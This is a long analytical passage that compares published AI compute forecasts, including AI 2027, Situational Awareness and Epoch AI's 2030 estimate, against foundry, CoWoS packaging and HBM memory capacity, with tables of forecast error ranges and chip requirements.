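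Accurate forecasts of industry totals can hide all these errors. Bajarin cites a January 2024 forecast of total chip sales that was 2.3% too high for 2024. Actual sales in 2025 were 10.8% above its forecast for that year. The same forecaster could still have been wrong about packaging by a factor of two.

### Estimates in place of outcomes

The "later estimates" for CoWoS are not measurements, and some may be old forecasts. SemiMedia reported a projection of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for 2026. Epoch AI's year-end figures are exactly the same ranges, which could mean that the projection was right or that nobody had a better number.

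Ratios close to 1 therefore show very little. If TSMC really reached 80,000 at the end of 2025, the October 2024 forecast was exactly right and its ratio of 0.9 reflects an error in the later estimate. A ratio of 2.3 is much stronger evidence that a forecast was wrong, because TSMC's capacity at the end of 2024 would have to be less than half of the accepted figure for TrendForce's 2023 forecast to have been right.

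Micron also revised its own estimate of the 2024 HBM market, from $16 billion in December 2024, when the year was nearly over, to $18 billion later. A forecast of $17 billion would have been too high or too low depending on which estimate was used.

Creative Strategies also deserves some caution because it sells market research, doesn't name the third-party forecasters and often judges them against its own current model. Bajarin does distinguish reported outcomes from revised forecasts and says that only an outcome can prove a forecast wrong.

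### Why agreement among analysts is weak evidence

TSMC (2025) lists analysts from JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, UBS, Citi and KGI as participants in its July 2025 earnings call. These analysts hear the same executives, and several survey the same Taiwanese equipment makers. Newspapers then repeat their figures. For example, the Commercial Times reported JPMorgan's 2023 forecast, and TrendForce's news service, which works independently of TrendForce's researchers, repeated it. A reader could easily count this one forecast as three sources, or mistake it for TrendForce's estimate.

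Statistics gives a simple measure of how much shared sources matter. If n forecasts are equally reliable and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, they are worth

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for CoWoS forecasts, but in late 2024 and early 2025 three of them gave the same figure for 2025. MoneyDJ had 80,000, the January 2025 model in Bajarin's archive had just over 80,000, and Morgan Stanley had 80,000 in Wccftech's *TSMC's AI Chip Capacity Growth Ahead Of Schedule Says Morgan Stanley*. If the later estimates are right, DIGITIMES Research was closer with its lone figure of just over 65,000.

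A second estimate is more useful if it is based on different evidence, such as tool orders with delivery dates, chip shipments or a memory maker's reported growth in bits.

### How wide a range to use

The record suggests multiplying a central CoWoS forecast by the factors below.

| Years ahead | Multiply the forecast by | A forecast of 200,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.85 to 1.3 | 170,000 to 260,000 |
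| Two | 0.7 to 2 | 140,000 to 400,000 |
| Three | 0.5 to 2.5 | 100,000 to 500,000 |

These ranges are judgements rather than statistical intervals, because the forecasts share sources and all come from a single boom. The one-year range fits the forecasts made 9 to 14 months ahead. For two years, the ratios run from 0.9 to 2.5. The upper limit leaves out the August 2023 forecast, which analysts made before they understood the scale of AI demand. The table has no CoWoS forecasts made three years ahead, so the last row is mostly extrapolation.

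The lower limits allow for a slump. CoWoS has not had one yet, but in 2025 ASML missed its 2023 target for EUV machines by half.

Forecasts become much less certain after the first year because TSMC has already ordered most of the tools it will be running within 12 months. Tom's Hardware reports that lead times for these tools used to be three to six months and are now as long as eight. Capacity should therefore exceed forecasts by a wide margin within a year less often than it did in 2023.

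For HBM, forecasters should apply the ranges to gigabytes and widen the first to about 0.8 to 1.4. The starting volume is uncertain by 10% or more, and a failed customer test can delay one producer's supply by months.

Expressing the error as time also helps. If CoWoS capacity grows by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 a year, a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.3 misses the date at which TSMC reaches a given capacity by five to eight months. A forecast that is off by a factor of 2 misses it by 13 to 21 months, which can affect a fast scenario more than any of its assumptions about chip design.

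When several inputs are about equally scarce, output will probably fall below the central estimate. Suppose logic, packaging and memory each have an even chance of reaching the level a scenario needs. If their errors were independent, all three would reach it only one time in eight. But strong demand raises all three together, so the chance is higher, though still less than half unless they always move together.

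A scenario fails the check only if it needs more capacity than the top of the forecast range, and passes only if it needs less than the bottom. Forecasts for the end of 2028 centre on about 240,000 CoWoS wafers a month, so the two-year range runs from about 170,000 to 480,000. A scenario in which accelerator output triples in both 2027 and 2028 needs 540,000 to 800,000 wafers a month, so it would fail even if today's forecasts were too low by a factor of two.

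## Checking AI 2027 against foundry, packaging and memory capacity

AI 2027's compute forecast requires factories to make 60 million H100e in 2027, one and a half times the total stock it forecasts for the end of 2026. Current estimates of packaging and total wafer capacity leave room for this much output. N3 wafers and memory leave much less room, and whether there is enough memory depends on which chips companies build.

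### The forecast and its reasoning

In his April 2025 forecast, Dean estimated that the world had 10 million H100e and projected that it would have 100 million by the end of 2027.

| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made, in H100-sized dies | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
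| Output, H100e | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at year-end, H100e | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Spending on AI data centres | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

Output is the product of the first two rows, with some rounding. Dean forecast the two rows separately.

Dean assumes that computing power per unit of area grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, a rate he took from a historical trend and checked against Nvidia's plans. His projected Rubin gains a factor of 2.5 per unit of area over the H100 in three years. His estimate of the total gain from the B200 to Rubin combines three guesses: a factor of 1.2 from more silicon, 1.7 from moving to N3, and 1.1 from everything else. These multiply to 2.24, slightly less than the 2.4 he uses, so his assumptions support a Rubin worth about 5.6 H100e instead of 6.

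Dean forecasts that chip area will grow by a factor of 1.65 a year. TSMC had announced packaging growth of 1.6 a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected the same growth in demand for memory. But Dean assumed that packaging and HBM lines would keep doubling each year, because both had expanded 2.5-fold in 2024. He then divided by 1.2 a year to account for rising difficulty, from lower yields and converting lines to new products in packaging, and from taller stacks in memory.

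Logic wafers don't limit output in the forecast until after 2027. Dean assumed that TSMC made 2.5 million N5 and N3 wafers in 2023 and that each could hold about 28 working H100-sized dies, for a total of 70 million. The 25 million dies he projects for 2027 would be 36% of that total even if TSMC added no capacity. The wafer count looks too high for 2023, since Epoch AI's quarterly estimates don't reach 2.5 million worldwide until 2024. But 28 dies per wafer is well below the 43 that a 70% yield gives, so the two differences partly cancel.

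Dean expects a wafer shortage to slow the growth in chip area to about 1.25x a year after 2027. If chips keep improving by 1.35x a year, output would grow about 1.7x a year and reach roughly 100 million H100e in 2028.

### The check for 2027

The chips are harder to identify, because Dean forecasts an average. His 2.4 for 2027 is close to Rubin's 2.5, so he in effect assumes that nearly everything made that year performs like Rubin. The table uses the same assumption in every row but the last, converting the 60 million H100e to 10 million Rubins.

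| Input | Calculation | Needed | Supply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 and N3 wafers, accelerator dies only | 25 million dies × 23,400 per million | 585,000 | 3.8 million (made in 2025) | Enough |
| N3 wafers, with companion chips | 10 million × 156,000 per million | 1.56 million | about 1.7 million for AI | Close to the limit |
| CoWoS wafers | 10 million × 79,000–115,000 per million | 0.8–1.15 million | about 1.9 million | Enough |
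| HBM, if all chips are Rubins | 10 million × 297 GB | 3.0 billion GB | about 5.5 billion GB | Enough |
| HBM, at the B300's ratio | 60 million × 115 GB | 6.9 billion GB | about 5.5 billion GB | Short by a fifth |

The supply figures for N3, CoWoS and HBM cover 2027, shifted earlier by the 8 or 16 weeks it takes to turn each input into a finished accelerator.

**Logic.** At any plausible yield, the accelerators' own dies need less than a quarter of the wafers that foundries made in 2025. They need about 820,000 wafers at a yield of 50%, about 480,000 at 85%, and 890,000 at Dean's 28 dies per wafer.

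N3 capacity is much tighter. TSMC's N3 lines should make about 1.9 million wafers in 2026. If capacity grows by a quarter in 2027 and AI takes the 86% share that Chiam and colleagues expect, AI gets a little over 2 million. Counting back 16 weeks leaves about 1.7 million, and 10 million Rubin systems would use more than 90% of them. Supplying the same 60 million H100e with Google's TPU v7s would take 26 million chips and about 1.9 million N3 wafers, more than the 1.7 million available. B300s would reduce demand for N3 because they use N5, but they need far more memory for the same computing power.

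**Packaging.** TSMC should be able to package about 2 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, and Rubins would need between 40% and 60% of that. Server CPUs will take some of the rest, including up to 270,000 wafers for AMD's Venice. Even if capacity were 15% below forecast, the bottom of the one-year range, there would still be enough for both.

**Memory.** The 6.9 billion GB needed at the B300's ratio is 2.4 to 3 times the 2.3 to 2.9 billion GB sold in 2025. The supply figure in the table is the 4.4 billion GB implied for 2026 plus 30% growth, which follows from TrendForce's forecast of HBM's wafer share.

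### How the result changes with the chips

The next table divides the same 60 million H100e among different chips. The logic wafer figures cover only the accelerators' own dies and assume a 70% yield. The memory figures include packaging losses.

| Chips made in 2027 | Packages | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Rubins, worth 8.2 H100e each | 7.3 million | 0.4 million | 0.6–0.8 million | 2.2 billion GB |
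| All Rubins, worth 6 H100e each | 10 million | 0.6 million | 0.8–1.15 million | 3.0 billion GB |
| Half the computing power from Rubins (6), half from B300s (2.5) | 17 million | 0.8 million | 1.2–1.5 million | 5.1 billion GB |
| All B300s, worth 3.8 H100e each | 15.8 million | 0.7 million | 1.0–1.2 million | 4.7 billion GB |
| All B300s, worth 2.5 H100e each | 24 million | 1.1 million | 1.5–1.8 million | 7.1 billion GB |

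One value for Rubin is Dean's projection, and the other comes from Nvidia's later 8-bit specifications. The two values for the B300 differ only in number format. Rating the B300 by its 4-bit speed reduces the estimated number of chips and amount of memory by a third, but those chips would provide less 8-bit and 16-bit computing power than Dean means by 60 million H100e.

There is enough packaging capacity in every row, although a year in which every AI chip was a B300 would leave little for CPUs. The memory needed ranges from less than half of the expected supply to well above it.

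The B300's ratio may understate how much memory the forecast requires. In 2025, the four largest designers used about 90% of HBM supply, or roughly 2.3 billion GB. The chips that shipped about eight weeks after that memory total around 15 million H100e, which works out to about 150 GB per H100e. Part of that memory was still in Nvidia's inventory, but older chips such as the H200 also have a lot of memory relative to their speed.

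For 5.5 billion GB of memory to cover 60 million H100e, the average has to fall to about 92 GB per H100e. Rubins need 49 GB per H100e, including losses. They would have to supply about 40% of the year's computing power if all other chips needed as much memory per H100e as the B300, and nearly 60% if the others matched the 2025 average. Nvidia accounts for just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Rubins would therefore have to make up between two-thirds and almost all of Nvidia's output in 2027, unless other designers' new chips need similarly little memory per H100e.

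Nvidia has changed generations this quickly before. By early January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Google's newest chip, the TPU v8i, could also help. Broadcom has begun production shipments, and its chief executive claims that the chip matches or beats Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. But Broadcom sells the chip, and a performance comparison doesn't show how much memory it uses.

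Dean's own list of chips for 2027, however, includes a version of Rubin Ultra with 768 GB of memory, based on rumours of 12 stacks per package. Ten million packages with that much memory would need 7.9 billion GB. His limit on HBM growth assumes that memory grows in proportion to chip area, so it leaves out increases in memory per unit of area. Memory per H100-sized die is 80 GB for the H100 and 144 GB for the B300, and would be 320 GB for a 768 GB chip with Rubin's projected silicon. Nvidia's tests of Rubin Ultra with less memory make 320 GB unlikely for 2027.

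A memory shortage would delay the forecast compute growth by months rather than years. The expected memory supply in 2027 would be enough for about 37 million H100e at the 2025 average of 150 GB each. Adding these to the likely stock at the end of 2026 gives a total of roughly 80 to 85 million.

### The score so far

| | Dean, April 2025 | Estimates since |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2024 | 5 million H100e | about 5 million |
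| Output in 2025 | 11 million H100e | about 13 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 42–49 million sold (projected) |
| Growth in yearly CoWoS output | 2.0 a year, or 1.65 after difficulty | 2.1 in 2025, 2.0 in 2026 |
| Growth in yearly HBM output | 2.0 a year, or 1.65 after difficulty | 1.9 in 2025, 1.5–1.9 in 2026 |
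| Rubin | mass production in late 2026 | shipping by October 2026 |

The output estimates for 2024 and 2025 follow from Epoch AI's findings that the stock tripled in 2025 and that the computing power added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Dean's figure of 18 million was slightly low if it means chips sold and slightly high if it means chips running.

The growth rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* implies a stock of about 31 million H100e in mid-2026, so companies bought about 11 million in the first half. If they buy the same number in the second half, the stock reaches 42 million by the end of the year. If sales keep growing at the 2.5-fold yearly rate seen since 2024, it reaches 49 million. Getting to 100 million in 2027 would then require that year's sales to be 2.6 times those of 2026 in the first case, slightly above the recent trend, or 1.8 times in the second, well below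 it.

Dean's totals are closer to the actual figures than the assumptions behind them. AI chips used about 380,000 advanced wafers in 2025. At 43 good dies per wafer, that is 16 million H100-sized dies, compared with Dean's 9 million. His figure of 28 dies per wafer would give 10.6 million, but the number of CoWoS wafers used that year also supports an estimate of about 16 million. Those dies went into chips worth roughly 16 million H100e, so computing power per unit of area was around 1.0 times the H100's, instead of the 1.22 he expected. Factories made more silicon than he forecast, but it provided less computing power per unit of area, partly because the total includes cut-down products such as the H20.

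His discount for difficulty explains some of the gap in silicon. TSMC beat its plan and doubled CoWoS output, as he predicted, but a CoWoS wafer carries about as much logic for the B300 as it did for the H100, roughly 30 H100-sized dies. The switch to larger packages therefore reduced capacity much less than he allowed for. The discount was more accurate for memory. HBM volume should grow by a factor of about 3.8 to 4.8 from 2024 to 2027, and growth of 1.65x a year over those three years gives 4.5x, which is within that range.

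The same two errors probably continued in 2026. Blackwell delivers about 1.25 H100e per H100-sized die, so an average of 1.64 would require almost a third of the year's silicon to perform like Rubin, but Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. At Blackwell's efficiency, 25 million H100e takes 20 million dies instead of 16 million. The 1.3 million CoWoS wafers expected for the year can hold almost 40 million.

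Dean's clearest mistake was to think wafers "very unlikely" to limit AI chips before 2028, when N3 was already short in 2026. He had treated N5 and N3 as a single supply and counted only the accelerators. His 16 million dies for 2026 would need about 375,000 wafers, but AI is expected to use about 1.1 million wafers of N3 alone, including those for CPUs and networking chips. He also started from 2023, when these lines sometimes ran at 70% of capacity, and that slack was gone by 2026.

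The shortage hasn't pushed the stock below his forecast so far, because Blackwell uses N5. It matters more in 2027, when most of the growth has to come from N3 chips.

Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, a level Dean forecast for 2027. Some of that money pays for sites that will open later. But if sales come to about 29 million H100e, the spending also suggests that each H100e costs more than the roughly $24,000 implied by Dean's figures for the year. Rising memory prices would increase that cost.

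### Readers' objections and Dean's replies

Dean answered readers' comments under the name romeo. Most of the technical objections came from a reader called Vladimir, and Dean accepted several of them.

Vladimir estimated that Rubin would be twice as fast as Blackwell, while Dean forecast 2.4 times as fast. Dean replied that his factor was also about 2.0 after adjusting for die size. So they agreed on performance per unit of die area and differed on how much silicon each package would contain. If Rubin has only two large dies, as Blackwell does, it is worth about 5 H100e by their estimate, and the forecast would need 12 million packages instead of 10 million. Each interposer would be smaller, so CoWoS demand would hardly change, but memory demand would rise from 3.0 to 3.6 billion GB.

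Vladimir expected companies to start training models on Rubin in 2027, or in late 2026 at the earliest. Dean agreed, saying he expected Rubin to come into use in early 2027. He also accepted an upper limit of 10²⁸ FLOP, counted in 16-bit operations, for models trained by late 2026. Neither discussed how Rubin arriving that late would affect the forecast's 2026 production figures, which already assume better chips than Blackwell.

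Vladimir also argued that companies might hold back on buying Rubin chips because Rubin Ultra, a much larger step, was due a year later. Dean said he had written the forecast before he knew about those plans, but that by this point in the scenario, fast AI progress creates urgent demand for chips to run experiments and automated researchers. That reply depends on the AI capabilities the scenario assumes. Even without them, buyers don't seem to be waiting, since SK Hynix and Samsung have already sold their 2027 memory and customers are asking for more.

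Another exchange concerned OpenAI, which a news report had suggested would get only a modest number of GB200s. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a GB200. Dean took it to mean two Blackwell GPUs and one CPU, which makes 100,000 of them worth about 500,000 H100s. Counting a GB200 as one GPU halves that total. Dean said he would be "very surprised" if OpenAI had less than about 1 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts the actual figure at about 1.7 million. If OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold again in 2026, it will end the year with nearly 7 million H100e, close to the average of 7 million that Dean gives his leading company for the first quarter of 2027.

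Some readers doubted the scenario's forecast that the leading company's revenue would reach $140 billion in 2027. Dean replied that AI 2027 is a modal forecast, meaning a single most likely story, and is on the faster side of what its authors expected. He wrote that anyone who rejects $140 billion as a median forecast agrees with them. This defence doesn't apply to his chip production forecast, which has to be judged as an ordinary forecast because he describes that work as relatively independent of the scenario.

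### Which figures depend on AI capabilities

The scenario's AI progress affects the production forecast in one place. Dean raises his 2027 estimate of computing power per unit of area from 2.2 to 2.4 because he expects AI to help companies design specialised chips. The increase adds about 5 million H100e to the year's output.

That increase is hard to achieve in time. Dies must be finished by mid-June, so AI that first becomes good at chip design in 2027 comes too late to affect that year's production. Companies can still get specialised chips through ordinary engineering. Broadcom has already started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, according to CRN.

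Dean imagines AI 2027's automated researchers running on a 2027 inference chip with as much silicon as 60 H100s and 360 memory stacks bonded directly on top of the logic. The silicon would cover about 49,000 mm², four times the area of the largest interposer TSMC plans for 2028. The chip's memory capacity is unclear, since the table lists 17.8 terabytes but 360 stacks of 24 GB hold only 8.6 terabytes.

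The scenario doesn't depend on this chip, though. By the end of 2027, the leading company uses 10,000 of them to run about 600,000 copies of its AI. About 375,000 Rubins would provide the same total memory bandwidth. At 6 H100e each, they would take up 15% of the company's computing power instead of the 6% in the forecast. The company could run the copies on ordinary hardware if it cut some of its experiments or training.

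A supply check can't test what those copies can do. In Dean's forecast, the main model shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027 while improving from a human-level researcher to superintelligence. Both changes come from assumed advances in algorithms, so factories could deliver all 100 million H100e without either happening.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, finds that compute growth was "mostly on pace", but that progress on all quantitative measures together was only about 65% of the predicted speed. The 65% figure is an average over categories, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the scenario expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.

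The possible exception among the compute forecasts is the size of the largest training run. AI Futures Project guesses, with wide uncertainty, that by early 2026 no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In AI 2027, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP finishes in February 2026. Dean's rule of thumb is that an H100 performs about 10²¹ FLOP a month in training, so the run would need 500,000 H100e for eight months. OpenAI had more than three times that many by the end of 2025. If the larger run didn't happen, a lack of chips is probably not the main reason.

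## Checking scenarios that reach 2030 and beyond

Leopold Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster looks feasible for one company by 2030 if it has 100 million H100e, but a 100 GW cluster would take at least 30% of the world's CoWoS wafers for three years. Situational Awareness gives both figures for the same cluster, but 100 GW would now supply more than 100 million H100e because chips deliver more computing power per watt than Aschenbrenner assumed in June 2024.

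### The cluster forecast

Aschenbrenner started from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which had about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. He counted these as the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100s. He then extended the trend in training compute, which was growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year (half an order of magnitude).

| Year | Largest training cluster | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | billions of dollars |
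| 2026 | 1 million H100e | 1 GW | tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million H100e | 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million H100e | 100 GW | over $1 trillion |

The power column is based on 1 kilowatt per H100e. A real H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, so the column already includes some gain in efficiency. The cost is based on the assumption that a dollar buys about 35% more computing power each year.

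The 2026 row has proved accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e, and it expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million. Manufacturing capacity isn't an obstacle to the 2028 row, because ten million H100e would be 1.2 to 1.7 million Rubins, which need fewer than 200,000 CoWoS wafers.

### Why 100 million H100e is no longer 100 GW

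If each Rubin accounts for 2.8 kilowatts of site power and is worth 6 to 8.2 H100e, it needs 0.34 to 0.47 kilowatts per H100e. A 100 GW cluster of Rubins would then contain 210 to 290 million H100e, two to three times the number in the essay.

Chips made around 2029 should be better still. Dean's factor for computing power per unit of silicon is 1.35 a year, and Epoch AI measured a factor of 1.28 a year for computing power per watt from 2010 to 2024. As a rough estimate, two years of growth at these rates after Rubin would give 1.8 times the computing power per unit of silicon and 1.6 times as much per watt.

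The table converts the whole cluster. The 100 GW column uses Patel's wafer coefficients, and the other two scale them down.

| For the whole cluster | 100 million H100e, 2029 chips | 100 million H100e, Rubins | 100 GW of Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin-sized packages | 7–9 million | 12–17 million | 36 million |
| N3 wafers, or newer | 1.0–1.4 million | 1.9–2.6 million | 5.5 million |
| N5 wafers | 0.1–0.2 million | 0.2–0.3 million | 0.6 million |
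| CoWoS wafers | 0.5–1.1 million | 1.0–1.9 million | 2.8–4.1 million |
| DRAM wafers | 3–8 million | 6–8 million | 17 million |
| Site power | 21–28 GW | 34–47 GW | 100 GW |

The DRAM range for 2029 chips is wide because their memory capacity isn't yet known. The low end applies if they have as much memory per unit of silicon as Rubin, and the high end applies if they have as much memory per H100e as Rubin.

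The essay's argument supports the chip count better than the power figure, because it extends a trend in compute and then converts the result to electrical power. The cost column also agrees with the chip count. At Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt, the 21 to 28 GW implied by the chip count would cost $1.0 to $1.4 trillion, while the 100 GW in the power column would cost $5 trillion.

However, Aschenbrenner wrote in a note that if efficiency improved unexpectedly, he would expect companies to use the same amount of electricity to get more computing power. That would make 100 GW the fixed quantity, but it would also multiply the cost of a cluster he had already described as "a truly extraordinary effort", perhaps one for a national consortium. A check should therefore use 100 million H100e as the main case and treat 100 GW as a much more ambitious one.

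### How much the factories might make by then

Few published forecasts of capacity go past 2028, so the supply side needs assumptions:

- Output of N5, N3 and N2 wafers grows from 3.8 million in 2025 by 14% a year, SEMI's forecast for capacity at 7 nm and below, or by 25%, TSMC's rate for N3 and N5.
- CoWoS capacity is 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 240,000 at the end of 2028, then grows by 30% a year.
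- HBM supply grows by 30% a year from 4.4 billion GB in 2026.
- DRAM wafer output grows by 2% in 2027 and then by 15% a year, the rate that SK Hynix plans for itself.

| Output in the year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic, million wafers | 4.9–5.9 | 5.6–7.4 | 6.4–9.3 | 7.3–11.6 |
| CoWoS, million wafers | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| HBM, billion GB | 5.7 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 12.6 |
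| DRAM, million wafers | 19 | 22 | 26 | 29 |

These figures are precise enough to distinguish a scenario that needs a tenth of supply from one that needs all of it. They are too rough to resolve a gap of 20%, because CoWoS forecasts made two years ahead have sometimes been off by a factor of two.

### Building the cluster over one, two or three years

A cluster running at the end of 2030 needs its logic dies finished by about mid-June of that year. A one-year build therefore uses wafers from mid-2029 to mid-2030, and a three-year build starts in mid-2027. The table shows the share of world output the cluster would need during the build. The last column uses 2029 chips throughout.

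| Length of build | 100 GW: advanced logic | 100 GW: CoWoS | 100 GW: DRAM | 100 million H100e: CoWoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 58–89% | 73–106% | 62% | 14–27% |
| Two years | 32–47% | 41–60% | 33% | 8–15% |
| Three years | 24–34% | 30–44% | 24% | 6–11% |

A one-year build of 100 GW fails because it would need most of the world's packaging capacity for that year, which no company could get. A three-year build needs less each year, but its first chips would be over three years old when the last ones arrived. The buyer would also have to start ordering in 2027, when memory is already sold out.

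A company that got a tenth of the world's new AI computing power could build the smaller cluster, 100 million H100e, in two or three years. OpenAI already had about a tenth of the existing total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

But a company doesn't put all its chips in one training cluster. Aschenbrenner expected that serving users would eventually take "a strong majority" of all AI chips. If a company used a third of its chips for its largest training run, it would need 300 million H100e in total, which raises the same problem as the 100 GW case.

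Forecasts of the largest single system are also much lower. In a white paper, Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates to a system with two million chips and a hardware cost of about $200 billion. If each chip provided 11 to 15 H100e, as Rubin-sized chips from 2029 would, the system would have 22 to 30 million H100e, about a quarter of Aschenbrenner's figure.

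### The world's chips in Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner made a separate forecast for the whole world. He assumed that total investment would double each year, more slowly than the largest clusters.

| Year | AI investment | Accelerators shipped, in H100e | Share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | about 25% |
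| 2028 | $2 trillion | about 100 million | about 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 400% |

The first two rows look good so far. Chipmakers sold about 5 million H100e in 2024 and will probably sell 22 to 29 million in 2026. Chiam and colleagues' estimate of 1.1 million N3 wafers for AI in 2026 is 23% of the 4.8 million a year that Aschenbrenner counted for TSMC in 2024, and Blackwell's N5 wafers come on top of that. (He included N7, which most current accelerators don't use.)

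The row for 2028 is also achievable. Rubin chips totaling 100 million H100e need 3.6 to 5.0 billion GB of HBM, well below the 7.4 billion GB assumed for that year, and at most 1.9 million CoWoS wafers.

For 2030, the table's power column helps to narrow "many hundreds of millions" to a specific number. It lists the power use of the year's new chips as 100% of US electricity production, which averages about 485 GW. At 1 kilowatt each, that is about 485 million H100e. If chips keep improving at the rates above, this would take 24 to 33 million Rubin-sized packages, made from 1.9 to 3.8 million CoWoS wafers and 3.7 to 5.1 million N3-class wafers. That fits within the assumed supply if AI gets about half of advanced logic. The sites would draw roughly 80 to 110 GW.

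The world forecast gives the same mixed result as the cluster. Factories could plausibly make the chips, but 485 GW in one year is more than twice the 200 GW that Patel estimates even if every EUV machine is used for AI.

The essay's wafer numbers also came out high because Aschenbrenner held the chips constant, at 35 H100s per wafer. At that rate, all of TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024 would have made 168 million H100s. From this he concluded that a year's output could already supply the trillion-dollar cluster. This calculation covers only logic chips. He named packaging (CoWoS) and memory (HBM) as the main near-term limits, but called them "comparatively 'easy' to scale". He was right about packaging, which grew faster than almost anyone forecast, but memory has been harder to scale.

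He expected TSMC to need dozens of new fabs, each costing about $20 billion and starting 100,000 wafers a month. His own figures imply only 12, because quadrupling 2024 capacity to 1.6 million wafers a month means adding 1.2 million. With the better chips expected by 2030, the scenario would need 3.7 to 5.1 million wafers a year, which three or four fabs of that size could produce.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

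In August 2024, Epoch AI published a study of whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It looked at power, chips, data and the delays within very large training runs. Its median estimate was that factories could make enough chips for a single training run to use 100 million H100e, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. That median would be enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

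The figure of 100 million H100e has two meanings in the study, which makes it easy to misquote. It is the median estimate of what one lab could use for a training run larger than the existing trend implies. Epoch AI also calculated that an on-trend run, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would need almost 20 million H100e, so the world would have to make about 100 million if one lab can get a fifth of production.

The estimate works in five steps:

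1. Start with 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and let output grow by 5–20% a year. That gives 10 to 37 million wafers in total by 2030.
2. Assume that AI accelerators get about 20% of them, with the number of dies growing by 30–100% a year in line with packaging and HBM.
3. Give one lab 10–40% of the world's chips.
4. Let that lab use about 80% of its chips for training.
5. Run them for two to nine months.

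If one lab has a fifth of the world's AI chips and trains with 80% of its share, a single run on 100 million H100e implies a world stock of about 600 million H100e.

Several of the inputs now look cautious. Epoch AI cited TSMC's plan to expand CoWoS capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would have raised it from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 59,000. Estimates for the end of 2026 are twice that. Average growth, by a factor of 2.1 a year, was slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range. But the range covers the whole period to 2030, and growth is slowing. Current forecasts imply growth by a factor of about 1.6 a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2028, which is near the middle of the range.

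HBM has also grown faster than the lower forecasts Epoch AI cited. One analyst firm expected production volume to rise by 45% a year from 2023 to 2028, or about 2.1-fold between 2024 and 2026. The actual increase was probably around threefold, an estimate based partly on revenue. Epoch AI's assumption that the number of dies of a fixed size would grow in line with packaging has been fairly accurate, because a CoWoS wafer still carries about 30 H100-sized dies.

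The 20% share of wafers now looks like Epoch AI's least accurate assumption. In the middle of Epoch AI's range, it gives accelerators about 4 million wafers over the whole period. AI will probably use over 3 million N3 wafers in 2026 and 2027 alone, including those for server CPUs and networking chips. Epoch AI considered it plausible that Nvidia might outbid Apple and Qualcomm for TSMC's wafers, but left this out of the main estimate. As an upper bound, it calculated that giving AI all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below would make the largest possible training run about ten times larger.

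Together, these errors suggest that the median was reasonable or somewhat low, and the 20-fold range was wide enough to remain plausible despite them. Epoch AI expected power to limit training before chips did, but Patel now expects chips to be the tighter limit by 2028 or 2029.

### Europe 2031's path to 370 GW

Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown in its forecast, from a yearly growth factor of 2.2 to 1.25, mainly to the supply of EUV machines.

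The forecast gives only the first and last of these factors. If the factor falls by the same proportion each year, the stock grows from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 66, 126, 209, 301 and 376 GW at the start of the next five years. A draft of the forecast from May 2026 has 300 GW for 2030, so this is probably close to the path used in the forecast.

The paper then checks its total forecast of 373 GW against the supply of EUV machines. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031, which could make chips for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity goes to AI, the limit is 390 to 430 GW, so the forecast passes.

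The 780 to 870 GW is almost exactly what Patel's machines would make in the six years from the start of 2026 to the end of 2031, assuming 3.5 machines per gigawatt a year and counting only machines in place when each year begins. But the reconstructed path reaches 376 GW after five years, at the start of 2031, so that stock can't include chips made during 2031. In five years, the same machines could supply 580 to 650 GW, half of which is 290 to 330 GW.

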